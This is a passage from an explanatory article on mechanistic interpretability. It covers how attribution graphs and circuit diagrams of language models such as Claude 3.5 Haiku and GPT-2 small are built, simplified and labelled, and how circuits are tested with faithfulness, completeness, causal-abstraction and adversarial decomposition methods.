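A reader can quickly check the weights of a network with two hidden units. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and Nanda's pointed objects and socks could be any of those pairs. Many pairs never act together in a way that matters, but a reader can't tell from the labels which ones do.

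The small share of neurons that nobody understands also leaves gaps in circuit diagrams. If 3% of poles have no explanation, a circuit of 100 randomly chosen poles will have three blank boxes on average, and only about one such circuit in twenty will have none. Rare or subtle behaviour could depend on the blank boxes more than behaviour on ordinary text does, and an average over all neurons wouldn't reveal this.

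In a diagram of how a model handles one input, one box per neuron is now a reasonable default. Each box's label should give what made the neuron fire and what the neuron adds on that input. A diagram that covers many inputs needs a separate label for each of a neuron's modes and a way to show when each one applies. When a quantity lies along a curve through many neurons, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does, a single box for the whole curve is better.

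## How is a circuit diagram of a language model made, and what does it leave out?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) contains one of the best-known circuit diagrams of a language model. It shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A box labelled "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". The two paths meet at "say Austin". The diagram suggests that the model works out the state and then its capital, rather than repeating a memorised answer.

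These few boxes come from a dictionary of 30 million learned features. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to get from the dictionary to the diagram. Every step makes the diagram easier to read by removing something or replacing it with something simpler.

### Replacing the neurons

The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the original model's MLP blocks. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations, a transcoder reads the running vector that enters an MLP block and predicts what the block will add to it. Each feature works like an autoencoder's, except that totals below a threshold count as zero. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the predictions for that layer and every later one. Training again penalises using many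 features at once.

Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%, so Haiku was harder to imitate even with three times as many features in the transcoder.

This step removes the original neurons from the diagram, along with some of the order in which the computation happens. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues also tried a separate transcoder for each layer, which gave a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features that activate one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in layer 1, making the diagram much easier to read. But the layer-by-layer diagram also showed Copenhagen and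 Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one can't show. If the original model does this too, the shorter diagram gets the model's steps wrong.

### Filling in the errors

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, with attention left unchanged. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, a replacement model that often predicts a different token is poor evidence of how the original makes its predictions.

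For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If an MLP block outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node adds 3. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features are right. Even if the transcoder always predicted 0, the output would still match, because the error node would add 10.

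The share of the influence on the answer that comes from error nodes matters more. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can label them. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the words of the prompt. When Claude refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

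### Freezing attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights depend on the text in a complicated way, so to keep the arrows simple, the researchers record the weights the original model used on the prompt and hold them fixed. They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its running vector.

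The resulting diagram can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The diagram has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model picked out that word. An induction head would do this by finding what followed the earlier "Aunt".

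The graph for a multiple-choice question has a bigger gap. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list and to a feature active just after it, but omits the step in which the model selected 1945. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option and showed by intervening on them that they affect the answer, but much of their account remains conjecture. They say that frozen attention makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

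One remedy is to explain each attention weight by pairs of features, one at the word that attends and one at the word it attends to. With 235 active features at each word, a single head has 235² = 55,225 pairs for those two words alone. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for drawing and labelling graphs automatically, still omits this step. It cites Kamath and colleagues (2025), who traced attention through interactions between features. Shu and colleagues (2026) have proposed replacement models that also cover attention.

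### What an arrow means

Once attention is frozen, the strength of an arrow from one feature to a later one is the first feature's activation times the weight that links them. If "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 1. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

The graph shows only active features, but a feature's inactivity can also be essential to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and familiar names switch them off. The model answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because those features are off, so the graph omits part of the reason. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

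The result is an attribution graph, which is easy to confuse with a computational graph. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in a section headed "Explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs". A reader can use a computational graph to work out the output for a new input. The arrows of an attribution graph record influence on a single input and can't be used to compute the output for another.

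Three tiny networks, each with two inputs, x and y, show why. The graph describes what happens when x is 1 and y is 0.

| Network | Output for (1, 0) | Arrow from x | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 5y | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| relu(x − 2y) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x(1 − y/2), with the bracket as an attention weight | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because y is inactive and the attention weight is frozen, all three networks have the same attribution graph, a single arrow of strength 1 from x to the output. Yet they give three different outputs when y changes to 1. The graph accounts for the output on the original input but can't be used to predict the output on a different one.

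Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call their graphs "locally valid" and compare the model behind them to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but diverges from it farther away. The Dallas graph therefore explains only one completion, and Lindsey and colleagues had to make another graph to find out how Claude handles the same question about Oakland.

A diagram that covers all prompts would have to use the weights between features, without the activations. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many strong weights link features that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights linked such features. Giving more importance to pairs that are often active together made the connections of a "say a game name" feature easier to interpret. But this method can miss a feature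 that always switches another off, because the two are never active together.

The weights were more useful for a narrow task. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, they could interpret most of the connections. A diagram that covers many inputs may therefore be feasible for one skill at a time.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the strengths of all the arrows into a node, ignore their signs, and scale them to add up to 1. They then multiply along each path. If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.3 on "say Austin" by that route. If A is the table of scaled arrows, adding up paths of every length gives the total influences:

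B = A + A² + A³ + …

The program keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence on the answer, and then thins out the arrows in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues call the cut-offs arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable.

The table shows how the cut-off changed the graph for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or nodes the program removed.

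| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

A diagram that keeps 80% of the influence doesn't necessarily explain 80% of the behaviour, partly because the calculation ignores signs. Suppose a feature receives two arrows of +4 each and four of −0.5 each, for a total of 6. Ignoring signs, the two large arrows have 80% of the combined strength, so a program might keep only those. A reader who added them up would get 8 instead of 6.

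In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) kept only the most important transcoder features in two small open models and tested how strongly each model still preferred the right name over a wrong one at the end of a sentence. With 50 features per prompt, their best method for small circuits recovered on average 30% of the preference in Llama 3.2 1B and 34% in Gemma 2 2B. With 200 features, it recovered 43% and 55%. They consider circuits of 400 or more features too big for people to understand well, so they looked mainly at circuits of 200 or fewer. On this task, circuits of that size left out about half of the preference or more.

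### Merging features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group related features into supernodes, which become the boxes in the final drawing. In one acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so researchers merge the three into one box.

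Merging also compensates for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore stand for different sets of features on different prompts.

Researchers group features according to what they are trying to explain. One of the features in the "Texas" box responds to law and government in Texas, but the researchers ignored that part because it doesn't matter for this prompt. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. A reader who sees only the label can't tell that these choices were made.

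Finally, the researchers choose which boxes to draw. They often leave out features they consider boring, such as those indicating that a prompt is about numbers, even when the model needs them. The figure of 80% applies to the pruned graph, and the researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the final drawing explains. Lindsey and colleagues call their drawings "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

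### How good is the Dallas drawing?

The two-step story about Dallas is incomplete. The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" features that don't go through Texas. Late in the model, another feature makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

There is good evidence for the main path, however. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they turned off the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". They could not have predicted that city from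 knowing only that the "Texas" features mattered to the answer. Replacing Texas with somewhere outside the United States sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, so the circuit may not work the same way for all places.

The Dallas example is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone who sees only the published diagrams could easily overestimate how often the method works.

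### Automating the labels

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, but people still had to group and label the features, which can take an hour or two per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to do this. The model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens the feature promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups called supernodes, assigns the rest, and tidies up the result. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents.

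Patel and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about states and half about countries. In 97 of the 100, the system produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, it missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the right answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

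This is an impressive result for a method that needs so few resources, but GPT-5 mini saw the question and the model's likely answers when it wrote the labels, so it could have guessed that a "Texas" box belonged between Dallas and Austin. It was instructed to take names from the feature descriptions, which reduces the risk. The suppression test doesn't rule out a correct guess, since suppressing almost any influential group might make the right answer less likely. Swapping in another state, as Lindsey and colleagues did, is a stricter test of the label.

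The choice of features affects the boxes too. When Patel and colleagues used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, the system put only 21.6% of them into supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" box. The difference may reflect a weakness in the labelling system, which ignores how features are connected, rather than a lack of information in the neurons.

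*ADAG* does use the connections. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe the groups. A description's score depends on how well another model can use it to predict these contributions.

Arora and colleagues compared the system with a human expert on eight groups from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Their descriptions of what activates a group were about equally good, with average correlations of 0.77 for the system and 0.78 for the expert. The system described a group's effect on the output better, scoring 0.81 to the expert's 0.65. The comparison favours the system somewhat, because it could submit the best of 20 descriptions.

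Running the whole process automatically on Llama produced a "Dallas Texas" group. Removing it cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues repeated their analyses on a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Working with neurons avoids the need to train a transcoder, which takes much longer for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

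### When a sensible label is wrong

Automatic scores measure whether a label fits the features in a box, but a label can fit well without explaining anything. Addition is a good test case because researchers know a fair amount about how models do it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path that works out the last digit from 6 + 9 and another that estimates the size of the sum. Together they give 95.

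Patel and colleagues ran their system on about 200 addition problems in Gemma 2 2B. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes it produced had names that referred to a mechanism of arithmetic. Most of the others had names such as "plus sign" or named a digit in the problem. Yet in a sample of 20 graphs, a language model given a supernode's description picked the feature that belonged to it from ten candidates 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The labels described the groups well, but a reader would have learned almost nothing from them about how the model adds.

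People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one of Claude's features "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 followed in the texts that activated it. But the feature detects a 6 being added to a 9. Both labels fit those texts, but only the first implies that the feature should activate on 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. The researchers found the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit problem. They expect labels to be less reliable in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

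Some of Arora and colleagues' labels fit the prompts but not the effects of changing the neurons. They studied a prompt in which a hurried user has five leftover pills and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all of them at once. The system grouped the neurons involved and labelled each group. The researchers then switched each group off or doubled its activation. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

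| Label | Harmful answers with the group off | With the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The "pills safety redirect" group fit its name, since the model gave far more harmful advice without it. But switching off the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful advice altogether, the opposite of what its name suggests. The label is understandable, because the group had tended to be more active on versions of the prompt that led to less harmful advice. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group is responsible for following instructions in general. Every prompt in the experiment was about medication, so a general-purpose group could easily get a medical name.

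## How can a simplified circuit be checked against the whole network?

Arora and colleagues tested one box of a diagram by switching off one group of neurons. In the standard test of a whole circuit, the researcher leaves the circuit running, replaces the activations of everything outside it, and compares the outputs with those of the intact network. If the outputs barely differ, the circuit seems able to perform the task without the rest of the network.

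### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit that researchers have tested most. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the name that appears once (here, "Mary") to the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences.

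Wang and colleagues explained this with 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that information to shift the attention of a last group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they now copy "Mary".

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences share, including that a name should come next, but removes information about which name. Setting the outputs to zero would remove the average too, and later parts of the network may rely on it.

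Because of this choice, the test can show how the model picks between two names, but not why it expects a name at all. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks running. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads depend heavily on MLP blocks that the diagram doesn't show.

They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56. The circuit fell short by 0.46, achieving 87% of the full model's performance. Researchers call this kind of measure faithfulness, but because it compares outputs, it measures behavioural faithfulness.

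### Scores above 100%

A network may prefer the right answer slightly even after a researcher has replaced all its parts, and a circuit shouldn't get credit for that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, therefore subtract this baseline:

score = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

A score of 0 means the circuit adds nothing to the baseline, and 1, or 100%, means it matches the full model. The score can exceed 100% because a circuit can leave out parts of the network that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to a name and make the model less likely to output it. They suspect that these heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

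Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 1 and the network has three other parts, which add 4, add 2 and subtract 2. The full model's logit difference is then 5.

| Parts in the circuit | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +4, +2 and −2 | 5 | 100% |
| +4 and +2 | 7 | 150% |
| +4 and −2 | 3 | 50% |
| +4 only | 5 | 100% |

Leaving out the part that suppresses the answer raises the score to 150%. The circuit in the last row is more worrying. It leaves out two of the three parts but still gets a perfect score because the two errors cancel.

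Circuits found in real models can score above 100% too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48, or 348%, for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence. Such a score might be welcome when the goal is to find which parts help the model, but it is a bad sign when the goal is to describe everything the model does.

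Mueller and colleagues think both aims are legitimate and measure them separately. One measure rewards high scores, and the other penalises scores above or below 100%. They calculate both over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that a method's result doesn't depend on one favourable size. *Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a score for single prompts that also penalises overshooting and undershooting equally. With the same baseline, the circuits in the second and third rows would both get 0.5. The circuit in the last row would still get a perfect score, since no formula based only on the final output can detect errors that cancel.

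### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found another problem when they knocked out all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over their function.

A circuit that leaves out such backups can still get a high score. Suppose a network has two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either of them works. A diagram of just one reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. But if someone relies on that diagram and disables the sub-circuit it shows, the network will still give the right answer.

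Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion called completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness score for attribution graphs. If a circuit is complete, it and the full model should still perform about equally well after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. The circuit in the example fails this test because removing the first sub-circuit leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still works.

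Nobody can check every set, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small. Then they built up sets one part at a time, always adding whichever part made the gap larger. The circuit failed this check, the hardest of the three, with gaps as large as 3.09, almost as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

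They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that suppress names. It was more faithful, with a gap from the full model of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete. Judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the circuit that leaves out known parts of the mechanism.

Minimality is the opposite requirement: a circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. Removing any part should make a difference, at least once some other parts have been removed. A backup head meets this requirement because it matters once the regular name movers are gone. When the larger circuit was tested this way, every part changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some changed it by only slightly more.

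*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses simpler versions of these criteria. It tests necessity by removing the whole circuit and checking that the rest of the network fails, and it measures minimality as the share of the network's connections that are in the circuit. The necessity test would expose the missing sub-circuit in the example, but it tries only one of the many possible removals. Each of the study's 75 circuits also outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size. This is a weak test, because a random set of connections rarely contains an unbroken route from the prompt to the answer.

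### The choice of replacement

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that such a test requires, including what to put in place of the removed activations and whether to replace them at every word or only at some. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices. Small changes in method often led to very different scores for the same circuit.

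One of the six choices is whether to replace whole components or single connections, and it determines whether the test checks a diagram's arrows. A test that keeps a component usually keeps all its outgoing connections, including those the diagram doesn't show. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of specific connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. The 87% is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the arrows between them.

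The most common replacements today are averages and resampled activations, which come from the network's run on another prompt. The choice of that prompt partly defines the task. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that swapping the two names in the sentence can make different heads look necessary than changing the sentence's template does.

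Replacements can also change how the circuit behaves. Suppose a ReLU unit in the circuit receives −1 from another part of the circuit and 2 from outside the circuit. In the intact network, the unit's total input is 1, so it outputs 1. If the replacement supplies 0 instead of 2, the total is −1 and the unit outputs 0. The unit now looks useless even though it works in the intact network, and a circuit that leaves it out may get a better score.

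### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the worse of two circuits gets the better score on this kind of measure. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the network. The score measured how closely a circuit's probabilities for the next word matched the intact model's on 100 prompts. They then checked which circuit more often gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

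They started with published circuits, including the one for choosing a name, and made variants by swapping some parts for others from elsewhere in the network. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. The score misranked 4.4% of the pairs of variants on this task when the replacements were resampled activations, and 53.4% when they were zeros. With zeros, the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

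Next they ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. With resampled activations, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The mistakes were usually small, averaging between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. But an automatic method makes many such comparisons while it searches, so a bias in the score could lead it far from the best circuit.

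To test whether the replacements caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs that the score also misranked on the new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the intact model's signals outside them. They tried up to 50 selections of signals for each pair, and for 96 of the 100 pairs they found one that corrected the ranking, including on the new prompts. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore signals at about 5% of the places where they enter.

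This is good evidence that replacements affect the rankings. But the restored signals may carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Trying 50 selections might also overturn some correct rankings, so the result doesn't provide a better score.

Some of the 13.2% to 24.4% of misrankings may also be disagreements between two reasonable measures of behaviour. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%, while one circuit gives "Mary" 95% and another gives her 48%. The first circuit gives the same answer as the model, but the second has much more similar probabilities. Geng and colleagues would call the first one better, but a score that ranks the second higher isn't clearly wrong.

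Geng and colleagues also resampled activations outside the circuit when they measured behaviour on the new prompts, so their standard shares some of the score's faults. They say that it doesn't identify the true mechanism. By this standard, the published circuit for choosing a name agreed with GPT-2 small 99% of the time, while a published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model only 34% of the time.

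### Several circuits can pass

More than one circuit may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed.

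They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning each unit a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. On average, 536 sets of gates fitted each circuit, giving more than 45,000 interpretations across the 85 circuits.

Some of these differences are unimportant, because the count of 85 includes every circuit that works, and two of them may differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. A minimality test would remove some of these duplicates. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between the circuits, because using it that way would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra unit.

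The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, although the researchers searched only part of the space. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

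These are toy networks, and a language model has far more tasks to fit into its units. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but think anyone who believes this should show why. They also consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control a network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but less reassuring to someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour, because a second circuit may keep it going.

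The method of comparison also affects whether two circuits count as the same. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs and extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit overlapped a lot. But many heads had equal scores, and when they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. So someone could use the same two models to argue either that training reproduces circuits or that it doesn't.

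### Testing for an algorithm

The tests so far check which parts of a network matter. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether those parts also compute what the labels in a schema describe. It requires a mapping between the network's activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

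Suppose a network receives four numbers and must output "true" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes two variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and outputs "true" if they have the same value. For the input (1, 1, 3, 4), the first variable is true and the second is false, so the output is "false". For (5, 6, 2, 2), the first variable is false.

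A researcher can copy the first variable's value from the second input to the first input. Both variables are then false, so the algorithm's answer changes to "true". If the network uses this algorithm, copying the corresponding activations should also change its answer to "true". The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues used similar logic when they replaced "Texas" with "California" and Claude answered "Sacramento".

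Méloux and colleagues found that even this demanding test doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They tried two algorithms on their small exclusive-or network. One combines "at least one input is on" with "not both are on", and the other combines "x but not y" with "y but not x". Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's units.

The result also depends on how complicated the translation is allowed to be. The simplest kind matches each variable to particular neurons. A linear translation also allows weighted sums of activations, like the ones for temperature and humidity in the room controller. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, then, under a few further assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves the same task.

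The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some activation that can produce it. Roughly, the first lets a powerful enough translation work out the original input from the activations and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. The second lets it choose new activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the translation does the algorithm's computation itself, a perfect fit reveals nothing about how the network computes its answer.

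This can happen in practice because researchers usually train the translation to make the swaps succeed. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing a name. With a flexible translation, an algorithm for the task fitted models with random weights 100% of the time, although those models couldn't do the task at all.

Using test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training would have exposed the problem, because the flexible translation failed on them. Using a linear translation would have exposed it too, because the fit for the largest model then improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

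Limiting translations to linear ones assumes that networks store information in a form that a linear translation can find. A linear translation can pick out the whole plane that contains the weekday circle, so the limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Mueller and colleagues found that a method that trains linear translations worked best for locating an algorithm's variables in language models, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. But if a network stores something in a more complicated form, a linear translation will miss it, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

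### Parts that anyone can remove in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues make the replacement test much harder to pass. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each of a network's weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction in activation space and writes to another. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original weights, so the pieces stay within the network's own design, unlike a transcoder's features.

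Bushnaq and colleagues divided a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, about 10,000 of which turned out to be in use. On average, 205 were needed for each token. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, completely or partly, whereas the standard test would remove them all together.

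The difference matters when pieces cancel each other out. If one supposedly unneeded piece adds 5 to the answer's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing. Removing only the second raises the score by 5, which shows that the model was using both.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a more extreme example. Someone could invent a separate piece for every sentence in the training data, built to give exactly the model's output on that sentence, and then add one last piece to make up the difference between the others and the real weights. If each sentence's piece counts as needed only on that sentence, removing everything else always reproduces the model's output perfectly. Yet the pieces are only a lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the network. They fail the stricter test, because leaving some of the other pieces in place would disrupt the output.

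Nobody can try every combination of thousands of pieces, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues remove some pieces at random. They also run an attack, an automatic search that adjusts the removals step by step to do as much damage as possible.

The attack can reveal flaws in a diagram that looks convincing. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the model's pieces for this prediction both with and without attacks during pruning.

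| Pruning | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only those pieces | Probability of "her" under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
| With attacks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other that a pronoun often follows a verb like "lost". The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But like the circuit that scored 150%, the graph overshoots, predicting "her" more confidently than the model does. It shows what pushes the model towards "her" and leaves out the parts that favour other words and the parts that suppress those. Even the 150-piece graph overshoots, so it is also incomplete.

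The full set of pieces is only moderately robust. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how far an attack could shift the model's predictions by removing supposedly unneeded pieces. They measured the shift with a divergence that is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps of attack, the divergence was 0.83, which means the damaged model typically gave a word a little under half the probability the original gave it. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones.

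Requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible set of removals may be too strict. Thousands of tiny contributions with random signs mostly cancel, but an attacker can remove all the negative ones. With 10,000 contributions of size 0.001, that leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to 5, a large effect that would practically never occur in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only that a decomposition withstand the removals people are likely to make, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

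### What a passed test supports

A high score on the standard test supports only the claim that the circuit is enough to produce roughly the same outputs as the whole network, on prompts like those in the test and with a particular replacement for everything outside the circuit. The network may still have another way to produce the same answer, and the labels on the diagram's boxes may be wrong. A low score isn't conclusive either, since the replacements may have disrupted a circuit that works well in the intact network.

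A correct prediction about something the test didn't cover is stronger evidence. According to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, so repeating both names should cause more errors. They repeated Mary's name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

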